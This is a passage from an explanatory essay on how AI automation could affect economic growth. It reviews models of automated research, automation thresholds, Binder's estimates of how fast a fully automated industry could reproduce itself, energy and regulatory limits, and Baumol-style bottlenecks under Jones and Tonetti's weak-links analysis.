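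Suppose machines do all the research and the economy doubles both its capital and its research effort. Doubling capital multiplies output by 2^α, and doubling research effort multiplies it by 2^0.32. If α + 0.32 is greater than 1, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns. Reinvesting that output makes the next doubling come sooner, so growth keeps accelerating. With α at 1, output would rise by a factor of about 2.5, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that their argument only requires α to exceed 0.68.

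Hammond replies that the returns to research, measured today with human researchers, would probably fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers grew. Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one industry need not add up to increasing returns overall, because a better way of making pizza doesn't help anyone make hamburgers. This second argument has less force against the 0.32 figure, because Bloom and colleagues estimated it for the whole economy, so it already reflects research spread over many products. The first argument is harder to answer, because nobody has observed an economy with a hundred times today's research effort.

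If machines did all the research but people still had to do most of the production, α would stay at about a third, the sum would be about 0.65, and growth would not take off. Trammell and Korinek therefore conclude that automating production speeds up growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone may not do much for the long-run rate. In one of their cases, automating research raises technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent a year.

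Automated research could nevertheless cause a long burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of those chips has been doubling every ten months. A hundredfold rise in research effort would eventually multiply TFP by about 4.4 and, once capital had caught up, output by about nine. If this took 25 years, output would grow by about 9 percent a year. Automated research could also bring forward the automation of production, which would affect growth for longer.

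Machine researchers might also get better returns than human ones. As it expands, a laboratory can copy its best model instead of hiring less able people, and λ/β is 0.6 in one estimate that removes this decline in ability. For chip research, where efficiency has doubled about every 18 months, Trammell and Korinek infer a ratio of around 5, provided other industries contributed little to the progress. They report ratios above 1 for software.

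Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tests whether software research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI would have to use less computing for each task and also learn to do more tasks. If it only became more efficient, the research tasks it couldn't do would slow the whole process. If it only learned more tasks, the same chips would have to cover all of them and each would get less computing. Recent data suggest that the range of tasks is expanding fast enough. It is less clear whether efficiency is improving fast enough, because the estimated return is 1.07, just above the required 1, with an uncertainty range from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations.

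Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives similar odds, about 50 percent, that software improvements alone would lead to faster AI progress. It gives about 65 percent for better chip designs alone and about 80 percent for making more chips. Faster AI progress would raise GDP growth only as far as the rest of the economy could use it.

Research also needs more than thinking. Experiments take time, and some cannot start until others finish. Some knowledge comes only from making and selling things, so research that relies on it can outpace the wider economy only for a while. Patents and profits can also limit research, because investors have little reason to fund a new product if they expect a better one to replace it within weeks. Benjamin Jones (2025) concludes that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of research tasks it performs,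 how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the field's progress.

### How much automation would be enough

The AK model assumes that machines do all the work. The economy is far from that, so several economists have asked how partial automation would affect growth.

Machines might be able to build more machines while people are still needed to help produce what consumers buy. In Trammell and Korinek's version, consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital, where α is capital's share of income in producing consumer goods. If capital grew by 35 percent a year and α were a third, consumption would grow by 11.7 percent a year. This result assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, under which labour's share of income stays constant however much capital there is. If capital and labour were harder to substitute for each other than this, consumption would grow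 only as fast as workers' productivity.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the one-time gain if machines did most tasks so cheaply that all workers moved to the remaining fraction f. Output would rise by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is negative, and more so when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. If a tenth of tasks remain and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold, which is 30 percent growth a year over 17 years or 10 percent a year over 48 years. If a quarter of tasks remain and ρ is −2, output rises only eightfold. They consider this their least robust argument, partly because it assumes unlimited machine output on automated tasks and partly because the change could take a very long time.

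Epoch AI's GATE model simulates the transition year by year, combining a standard growth model with estimates of how investment in chips and software expands the set of tasks AI can do. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent when AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent. The model's default value of ρ is −0.65.

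These rates depend heavily on how quickly automation arrives. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, unlimited machine output on 30 percent of tasks would raise total output about 2.5 times at that value of ρ, equivalent to five years of growth at 20 percent. To grow at that pace for longer, the economy would have to automate more tasks.

Automation is fast in GATE because AI investment is so large. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, when the largest announced project was $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap, and they considered the model's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model omits delays in adopting new technology and does not treat robots separately, but it also omits TFP growth, and including that would raise its results.

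GATE includes a test with three changes meant to slow growth. Developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors thought there was an even chance that AI would never get past 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lost a task could not move to another. With these changes, growth was still 12 percent when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks. The result therefore depends less on any one of those assumptions, but the test doesn't cover the ones that GATE leaves out.

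Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find a still lower threshold in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has separate research sectors for software, computer hardware and the rest of the economy. Progress in each raises productivity in the others, and higher output funds more research. Their summary of the results, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, puts the threshold at 13 percent of tasks if automation is even across all sectors. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate.

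The 13 percent threshold is low largely because of hardware and software. If λ/β were a third in every sector, as it is economy-wide, a simple one-sector version of the calculation would put the threshold at two thirds of tasks. If it were 5, as Trammell and Korinek infer for chips, the threshold would be about 12 percent. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. The threshold is higher than 13 percent if chip research has benefited from progress in other industries, or if its returns fall.

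Davidson and colleagues use "explosive" differently, for growth that keeps accelerating, however slow it is at first. Suppose growth starts at 2 percent and the growth rate rises by half a percent of its own value each time the economy expands by 1 percent. Growth would take 80 years to reach 10 percent, and output would become infinite within another 20. Davidson and colleagues accept that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to show much effect. Their much faster scenario, in which output becomes infinite within six years, assumes full automation of software research and 5 percent automation everywhere else.

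Both of their calculations use the Cobb-Douglas form, so tasks that only people can do never hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti assume instead that such tasks are hard to replace, and find that automation would raise output by only 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060, compared with a future without the acceleration. Davidson and colleagues agree that these bottlenecks are important, but show that growth could still keep accelerating if machines took over new tasks quickly enough. It is uncertain whether they would. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model machines that learn new tasks from the data the economy generates, and find that growth becomes explosive once capital can accumulate. Yet even when machines eventually take over every task, they take over the last ones slowly. The share that people still do shrinks as a power of time, so if it took ten years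 to fall from 20 to 10 percent, it might take another 20 to fall to 5.

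## How fast an automated industry could reproduce itself

The growth rate in the AK model depends on A, which so far has been measured as the ratio of total output to total capital. That ratio counts both lathes and shopping malls as capital. A more careful estimate has to follow the supply chain, because machines need steel, steel mills need electricity and power stations need machines. The article series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) does this industry by industry for the United States. Damon Binder trained as a physicist and works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

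### Steel and machines

A simple model economy has 100 machines and makes only steel and more machines. In a year, each machine in the steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel, and each machine in the workshop turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine. A tenth of the machines wear out every year. Machines do all the work, and nobody consumes anything.

| Machines in the mill | Machines in the workshop | New machines a year | Net gain after wear |
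|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

With too many machines in the mill, steel piles up, and with too few, the workshop runs short of it. Growth is fastest when the machines are split evenly between the two, which adds 40 extra machines a year for every 100, a self-reproduction rate of 0.4 a year.

Algebra gives the same answer without trying every split. Suppose the economy makes m new machines a year. It needs m machines in the workshop and another m in the mill to supply the steel, or 2m in all. The new machines must replace the 10 percent of that stock that wears out and also enlarge it at the rate g:

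m = (g + 0.1) × 2m, so g = 0.4

With many industries, the equation becomes

x = Ux + Wx + gCx

where x lists the output of every industry. Per unit of output, U gives the goods that each industry uses up (such as the workshop's steel), C gives the equipment and buildings it needs, and W gives the replacements for whatever wears out. The self-reproduction rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies every line at once. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute it.

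These rates apply if new machines start work immediately, so that growth compounds continuously. At a rate of 0.4 a year, output grows 49 percent in twelve months and doubles every 1.7 years (ln 2 / 0.4).

### The estimate for the United States

Input-output tables list what every industry buys from every other. Binder took the 398 industries in BEA's 2017 tables and added BEA's estimates of the equipment and buildings each industry owns, along with the roads, water systems and public power stations that private firms rely on. If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, the self-reproduction rate would be 0.61 a year.

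Many plants stand idle for much of the week. Using a Census Bureau survey of factories, Binder estimates a rate of 0.77 if plants ran at full capacity within their existing shifts. The rate would be 0.85 if every plant ran day and night, as in a war, with the usual stops for maintenance (Binder calls this emergency utilisation). The theoretical maximum, with every machine running all 168 hours of the week, is 1.38. Binder expects the rate for an economy run by robots to fall between the last two.

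Including the cost of machine workers lowers the rate at emergency utilisation only from 0.85 to 0.79. Binder prices a humanoid robot's body at $30,000, reasoning that it uses much the same parts as a car. A robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, each costing $70,000 a year. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the rate would be 0.46.

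Binder then doubles the capital that mines and oil wells need per unit of output, to allow for poorer ores and a costlier energy supply. Binder next adjusts for construction time, assuming that a new building takes six months to become useful and new equipment takes one month. Waiting loses more output when growth is fast, because the steel in an unfinished factory could have been helping to make more steel. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, a six-month wait raises the output forgone for each unit of capital by about 35 percent, and a two-year wait more than triples it. Slower growth reduces the loss from waiting, so Binder solves for the growth rate and that loss together.

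The last adjustment is for consumption. Binder uses the saving formula from the previous section, (r − δ)/η, and the published figures match an η of about 1.5 and an impatience rate, δ, of about 10 percent a year. With these values, people at emergency utilisation reinvest a little over half of what they could.

| Growth rate per year, after each step | Current use | Full capacity | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
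|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If the economy reinvested everything, output would double every 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and every nine months at 168 hours a week. Allowing for consumption, the doubling times would be 2.2 years and 1.2 years respectively. The lowest figure in the table, 0.23, corresponds to growth of 26 percent a year, so it would have to be more than double the true value for growth to be below 10 percent.

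Coarser tables for other rich countries give free-labour rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose figures Binder considers unreliable. The US rate in those tables is 0.54, which is within this range and a little below the 0.61 from the detailed tables.

Although the tables are in dollars, the general level of 2017 prices doesn't affect the result. In the steel example, a higher steel price would change the dollar entries, but the economy would still add 40 machines to every 100. The method does assume that each industry keeps using the same inputs per dollar of sales as it did on average in 2017. That is a strong assumption, because at the fastest growth rate machinery would go from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. At that scale, firms might learn to make machinery more cheaply, or they might run into shortages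 that don't show up in 2017 averages. The calculation also leaves out trade, so it assumes that Americans could make the parts they now import at home, by similar methods.

### Starting from today's economy

Like the top row of the steel example, the US economy has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth. It has plenty of houses, offices and shops but makes few machine tools. In the second article of the series, Binder computes the fastest route from today's mix to the fast-growing one, using 71 broader industries and keeping consumption at its present level.

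Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since it starts from a small base. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. All production needs energy, so Binder treats utilities output as the best single proxy for the size of the economy:

| Years until utilities output reaches | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
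| Current use of plants | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These times assume no construction lags and reinvestment of everything beyond present consumption. With a half-year lag and half of GDP reinvested, the first doubling at emergency utilisation takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Utilities output would therefore grow by an average of about 17 percent a year during the first doubling and 35 percent during the second. With a one-year lag and a saving rate of 30 percent, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, or 11 percent a year. On these figures, energy output would grow at double-digit rates soon after full automation, but the self-reproduction rate is a poor guide to growth in the first several years.

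The starting size of the automated sector has a fairly small effect on how soon output doubles. In a simpler model, investors put a fixed fraction of GDP each year into an automated sector that reinvests all its own output. If they invest 13 percent, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1 percent, it doubles in about twelve. The difference is only seven years, despite a 130-fold gap in investment, because the automated sector grows exponentially. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, since most are in use and houses are poorly suited to being factories.

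At emergency utilisation, the number of robots in the model passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

### Faster methods of production

The estimates so far assume that robots replace workers in existing factories. The third article estimates how much faster the economy could grow if firms redesigned production for cheap labour but invented nothing new. An automated factory needs no offices, payroll staff or driver's cabs, and removing them raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, before depletion and consumption. Firms could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold over 30 years, so it would be wasteful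 to build a machine to last that long.

Returning to older, more labour-intensive methods would also speed up reproduction. American factories have spent decades replacing workers with equipment, which raises output per worker but also raises the capital needed per tonne of steel. As a result, the free-labour self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947. If robots were cheap, a mill with more robot workers and less other machinery could be the better choice. With all these changes combined, Binder's central estimate of the rate is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

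This range is much less reliable than the earlier estimates. Binder acknowledges that the limits on how far firms could lighten each kind of equipment come from an AI model's engineering judgement, not measurements. The article also assumes that regulatory delays vanish, and Binder did not recalculate the effect of depletion. Construction lags limit growth more at these speeds. In a one-sector economy where every machine takes L years to install, growth satisfies g = A × e^(−gL). With a one-year lag, doubling A from 1 to 2 raises growth only from 0.57 to 0.85.

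Davidson and Hadshar (2025) make a similar initial estimate in *The Industrial Explosion*, with fully automated factories doubling about once a year using present technology. They also expect an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output before there are many robots. They differ mainly in assuming that technology improves as production expands. They think the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

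If the number of robots starts out doubling every year, the formula makes it infinite after 1.4 years at one end of that range, where each doubling of the growth rate takes one doubling of robots, and after seven years at the other end, where it takes five. Nothing physical can become infinite, so the formula must fail at some point, and how soon depends on limits it leaves out.

### Robots and chips

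All of these rates assume full automation, at least in mining, construction, manufacturing and utilities. Machines are still a long way from having the physical skill those industries require. Whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters doesn't affect how fast factories can build more factories.

In the August 2026 essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder writes that AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models can operate robot arms and fly drones. Repairing a blast furnace is much harder than folding laundry. Full-size humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because firms make them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. The Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000.

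Binder argues that building a capable robot body is easier than controlling it. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have farmed and welded with simple hook prostheses. Binder concludes that robots lack control, and that an AI able to do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would have the spatial reasoning to provide it. This seems plausible for deciding what to do, but less convincing for work that depends on touch or on going months without a mistake, which remote jobs seldom teach.

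If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so by Binder's reckoning production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. At a growth rate of 0.32 a year, that would take about nine years, close to the ten-year test for sustained growth. After that, growth would depend on automating the last task. This assumes that the displaced workers could learn the remaining task and would move to wherever it was.

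None of this gives a date or a probability for full automation. Binder accepts that forecasts of slow growth may be right, but regards them as forecasts that full automation won't happen. A commentator who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, argued similarly but more critically that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair because the input-output tables can show that a fully automated industry would have enough steel and machinery to grow quickly, but they contain no evidence about whether robots will learn to run it.

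Chip supply is another weak point, since making advanced chips requires highly specialised equipment from a few suppliers. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5 percent of output and electronics for 6.4 percent, so a tenfold rise in the cost of computing would be affordable. Replying to a reader's comment, Binder adds that firms could make up for long lead times by expanding chip production earlier, but concedes that a broader industry category might hide a chip bottleneck. It may well do so, because an average recipe for all semiconductors cannot show that one kind of machine is unobtainable. In the same reply, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher than assumed would be a serious drag, but expects the cost to fall quickly.

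### Energy and raw materials

Energy is the strictest physical limit in Binder's calculations. The world has already extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and building the capital for an economy twice the present size would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels that remain. An economy five times the present size would need more oil than exists. Gas would last until the economy was about eight or ten times its present size, and coal would last longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

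The alternative is to run everything on electricity. Binder models this separately, using projected 2030 costs, and finds a rate before construction lags of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The main table has 0.70 at the same stage because it represents the switch away from fossil fuels only by doubling mining costs. The headline figure of 0.59 is therefore too high for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels. If lags and consumption reduced the electrified rates in the same way, growth would be roughly 20 to 25 percent a year instead of 38 percent.

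A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* raised a related objection, that a solar-powered factory can't double until its panels have generated as much energy as it took to make them. If that takes T years, the energy supply can't grow faster than 1/T per year. Today's panels take about a year, which limits growth to a rate of about 1 per year. This limit allows Binder's original estimate but rules out most of the faster range in the third article, unless panels can be made with much less energy.

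The recent growth of data centres does not show that power supply can expand very quickly, because they have been able to draw mostly on a grid that already existed. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But AI still takes only a few percent of US electricity, by Epoch AI's figures, whereas an industrial explosion would have to double the whole grid.

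Metals are less of a problem. Iron is abundant, and even the poorest ores contain about half as much iron as the best. Copper is the most worrying of the bulk metals. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, and below about 0.1 percent the energy needed to extract copper rises at least a hundredfold. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would need 3.3 times as much mining capital per tonne of copper. But metal mining is such a small part of the supply chain that even a twentyfold rise in this requirement for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.75. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical uses, though the parts would be bulkier.

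These estimates cover an economy up to about ten times the present one, which is only 3.3 doublings. At 38 percent annual growth, the economy would reach that size in seven years. Growth in the second decade depends on ores, land and energy sources outside the range Binder examined.

### Regulation and reinvestment

Most factories take one or two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Permits and legal challenges can add much more. By the one-sector formula above, a ten-year wait for all new capital would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.16, or 17 percent a year. Waiting for a permit delays the start but slows long-run growth less than this, because the firm hasn't yet bought the steel. A ban, or a cap on the land industry may use, would limit the size of the economy and not just postpone growth.

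Binder expects competition to defeat such limits. If one state refused the robots, investors would build next door, and a country that refused them would soon have a much smaller industrial base than its rivals. This argument holds only if some place permits the whole supply chain. A small country with permissive laws would still have to buy chips and machine tools from countries that might refuse to sell them.

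How much people would reinvest is just as uncertain. Binder takes η to be between 1 and 2, citing a survey of more than 200 economists whose answers averaged 1.35. With an η of 4, the higher value tried in the previous section, the 0.59 rate would give growth of 13 percent a year instead of 38, or 7 to 8 percent if the economy had also given up fossil fuels. High consumption and expensive clean energy could therefore together push growth below 10 percent under full automation, even if all of Binder's physical estimates are right.

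Rivalry between countries could raise saving well above what households would choose. Suppose two countries start at the same size, each with a self-reproduction rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years the first country's output is about twice the second's. A government that feared falling behind would have a strong reason to tax consumption and build factories. Much of that output might be weapons or more machinery, and Binder does not try to convert any of it into GDP.

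## Slow tasks and Baumol's cost disease

Factories could double every year or two only if machines did all the work of building them. If machines instead become extremely good at most tasks while people still do the rest at about today's pace, the total gain depends on how well extra output from the fast tasks can substitute for output from the slow ones, and on how long the slow tasks stay slow.

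### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how readily one thing replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If the relative price of two things changes by 1 percent, the relative amounts that people buy change by σ percent. Suppose computing halves in price relative to care:

| σ | Computing bought, relative to care | Spending on computing, relative to care |
|---|---|---|
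| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

When the elasticity of substitution (σ) between two goods is below 1, people buy more of the one that gets cheaper, but its share of spending falls. The elasticity also applies to tasks in production. A hospital with unlimited free scans still needs nurses, so σ between scanning and nursing is low.

Computers give some evidence about the size of σ. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that the share of US business income earned by computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, as one would expect if σ were below 1. Most published estimates measure substitution between capital and labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that favours 0.3 and newer studies that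 find 0.4 to 0.7, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between individual tasks must be lower than these figures, because part of the measured substitution comes from firms handing new tasks to machines. They use 0.3, and the worked example below shows that this choice matters a great deal.

### Baumol's two sectors

William Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it rises only occasionally. He attributed the difference to the role of labour. Air conditioner buyers don't care how many hours of work went into the product, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours. In teaching or live music, the labour is itself the product. A half-hour quintet takes five players a combined two and a half hours, and critics would object to any attempt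 to reduce that time.

Suppose output per hour grows at a rate r in the progressive sector and not at all in the slow one, and wages rise at r in both because workers can change jobs. The cost of a manufactured good then stays the same, while the cost of a concert rises at r without limit, even though musicians get no worse at their work.

What happens next depends on the buyers. If they keep dividing their spending in the same proportions, the output of the slow sector shrinks towards nothing relative to the rest. Baumol thought this had already happened to stately homes and fine hand-made furniture, and might happen to haute cuisine. If buyers insist on the same mix of quantities, workers have to move into the slow sector until almost everyone is there. Growth in total output is then

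g = r / (1 + K × e^(rt))

where K is the starting ratio of slow-sector to progressive-sector workers. With half the workers in each sector and r at 10 percent, growth starts at 5 percent and falls to 2.7 percent after ten years and 1.2 percent after twenty. If r were 100 percent, growth would start at 50 percent and drop below 1 percent within five years. In both cases total output can at most double.

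Slow productivity growth in an activity, even over a long period, may not be permanent. Retailing was one of Baumol's main examples of a slow activity, but in Jones and Tonetti's data its total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, as fast as in car-making. Baumol also conceded that recordings and broadcasts had become close substitutes for live performance.

### Cost disease and bottlenecks

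People often use "Baumol effects" to mean two different things, cost disease and bottlenecks. Cost disease is a shift in prices and spending. Haircuts become more expensive because barbers could earn more elsewhere, but the country can still train more barbers and have more haircuts along with more of everything else. A bottleneck limits output. If one kind of machine is essential for making advanced chips and its makers cannot quickly build more, hiring more people elsewhere does not produce more chips.

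Cost disease becomes a bottleneck when people need the slow activity in nearly fixed proportion to everything else and no workers are left to move into it. In Baumol's example with a fixed mix of outputs, total output keeps rising as long as workers are still moving into the slow activity.

Economists also call hard-to-replace tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link in the sense that unlimited amounts of all the others still produce only a finite total.

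### When most of the work becomes free

The arithmetic is simplest with σ at 0.5. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of the economy's costs are about to become free. Set every quantity to 1 today, and let X be the amount of work done on those tasks and Z the amount done on the rest. Output Y satisfies

1/Y = s/X + (1 − s)/Z

As X grows very large, the first term approaches zero and Y approaches Z/(1 − s). If the remaining work continues as before (Z = 1), output doubles when s is 50 percent and rises tenfold when s is 90 percent.

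That calculation wastes the people whose tasks the machines took over. If all costs are wages and anyone can do any job, the freed workers can multiply the remaining work by 1/(1 − s), and the gains become 4 times and 100 times. (Erdil and Besiroglu's 100-fold example from earlier is the same case, since their ρ of −1 corresponds to σ of 0.5.)

| Share of costs that becomes free | Freed workers | Output multiplies by | Growth per year if it takes 10 years | If it takes 20 years |
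|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stay idle | 2 | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 50% | Move to remaining tasks | 4 | 14.9% | 7.2% |
| 90% | Stay idle | 10 | 25.9% | 12.2% |
| 90% | Move to remaining tasks | 100 | 58.5% | 25.9% |

Ordinary growth of 2 percent would add to these gains. Each gain is a one-off, and growth falls back once the automation is complete. But a bounded gain can still produce a decade or two of double-digit growth if the automation happens quickly. Even if slow tasks put a ceiling on output, it doesn't follow that growth will stay low before output reaches that ceiling.

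Automated work would not be free, because computing hardware is limited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. If machines did only ten times as much of the automated work as people had done, and no workers moved to other tasks, automating half the economy would multiply output by 1.8 and automating nine tenths would multiply it by 5.3.

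The choice of σ matters more. The general formulas are (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) if the freed workers stay idle and (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)) if they move.

| σ | 50% free, workers idle | 50% free, workers move | 90% free, workers idle | 90% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
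| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times | 215 times | 2,150 times |

The best-known pessimistic numbers come from the left-hand side of this table. In an article summarised by Conversable Economist, Charles Jones calculates that replacing half of all economic inputs with AI would raise GDP by only 19 percent, which is what the formula gives when σ is 0.2 and the freed workers stay idle. Jones and Tonetti find that doing all cognitive work for free, which they estimate is a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Unlimited free software would add at most 2 percent if σ is 0.5 or below.

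These calculations hold the remaining human work fixed, a strong assumption when half the workforce has lost its job. If the displaced cognitive workers in Jones and Tonetti's example moved into that work, with the same σ of 0.3 and no extra capital, the gain would be about 48 percent. Spread over ten years, that is 4 percent a year, very high by recent standards but far from double digits.

### How fast machines have taken over tasks

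If slow tasks limit output, growth depends on how quickly machines take them over. In their 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that essential tasks that resist improvement can keep growth modest even when automation is nearly complete, but that growth can explode if AI takes over all production and research.

Their framework also explains why a century of automation has not sped up growth. Suppose machines take over the same fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. Workers then concentrate on fewer tasks, and output per worker grows by about x/(1 − σ) a year, if labour's share of income is stable and people do not get better at individual tasks. If σ is 0.5, automating 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives steady growth of 4 percent.

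Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks that machines do. There are no official statistics on this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises sources. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 to 150 tasks that were essential both in 1950 and now and that people could in principle do. They then asked it what fraction of each task machines did in each decade, and averaged the answers. For US private business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2 percent.

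The rest is growth accounting. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so at that moment the switch saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti therefore split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

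The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any other source of progress. In private business, labour-augmenting productivity grew 2.3 percent a year, so the baseline is at most 2.3 − 1.7/0.7, or about −0.1 percent a year. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and capital's average share was 0.35, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the old ones, TFP growth since then would have been 87 percent lower.

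The method depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this dependence the key "weak link" in their work. That draft put the advantage at 5 points or more in every sector, and by March they had lowered that figure to 3.

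### What Jones and Tonetti project

By the x/(1 − σ) rule, with σ at 0.3, growth of 10 percent a year would require machines to take over 6.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. That is four times the rate since 1950 and more than the computer industry achieved. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, the rate can rise over time because automation produces more ideas, which in turn produce more automation.

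They simulate two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been under steady growth (19 percent in the January draft). The second applies the computer industry's record to everything, so machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March version, growth is above 6 percent by 2030 and close to 10 percent by 2040. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls this second scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" in slides from May, where growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a later version of the paper also has 13 percent, with σ at 0.2 rather than 0.3.

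The best-known model of weak links produces double-digit growth within 15 years if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Growth then keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite, which in the March version happens before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones concludes that growth could explode, but slowly. He and the optimists disagree mostly about the speed of automation.

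In the slow scenario, the long-run growth rate is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly ideas, automation and output reinforce one another. If the population were constant and Φ below 1, long-run growth would be zero. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 and set n at 1 percent, which gives growth of 19 percent a year, though the economy takes more than a century to get close to that rate. With Φ at 0.90, growth would be 9 percent, and with Φ at 1 or above it would explode. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to distinguish these cases, so the model's projections for the distant future are close to guesses. Its projections for the next few decades are less sensitive to long-run assumptions. The path with full automation and the path where people always keep 3 percent of tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years.

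### The argument from history

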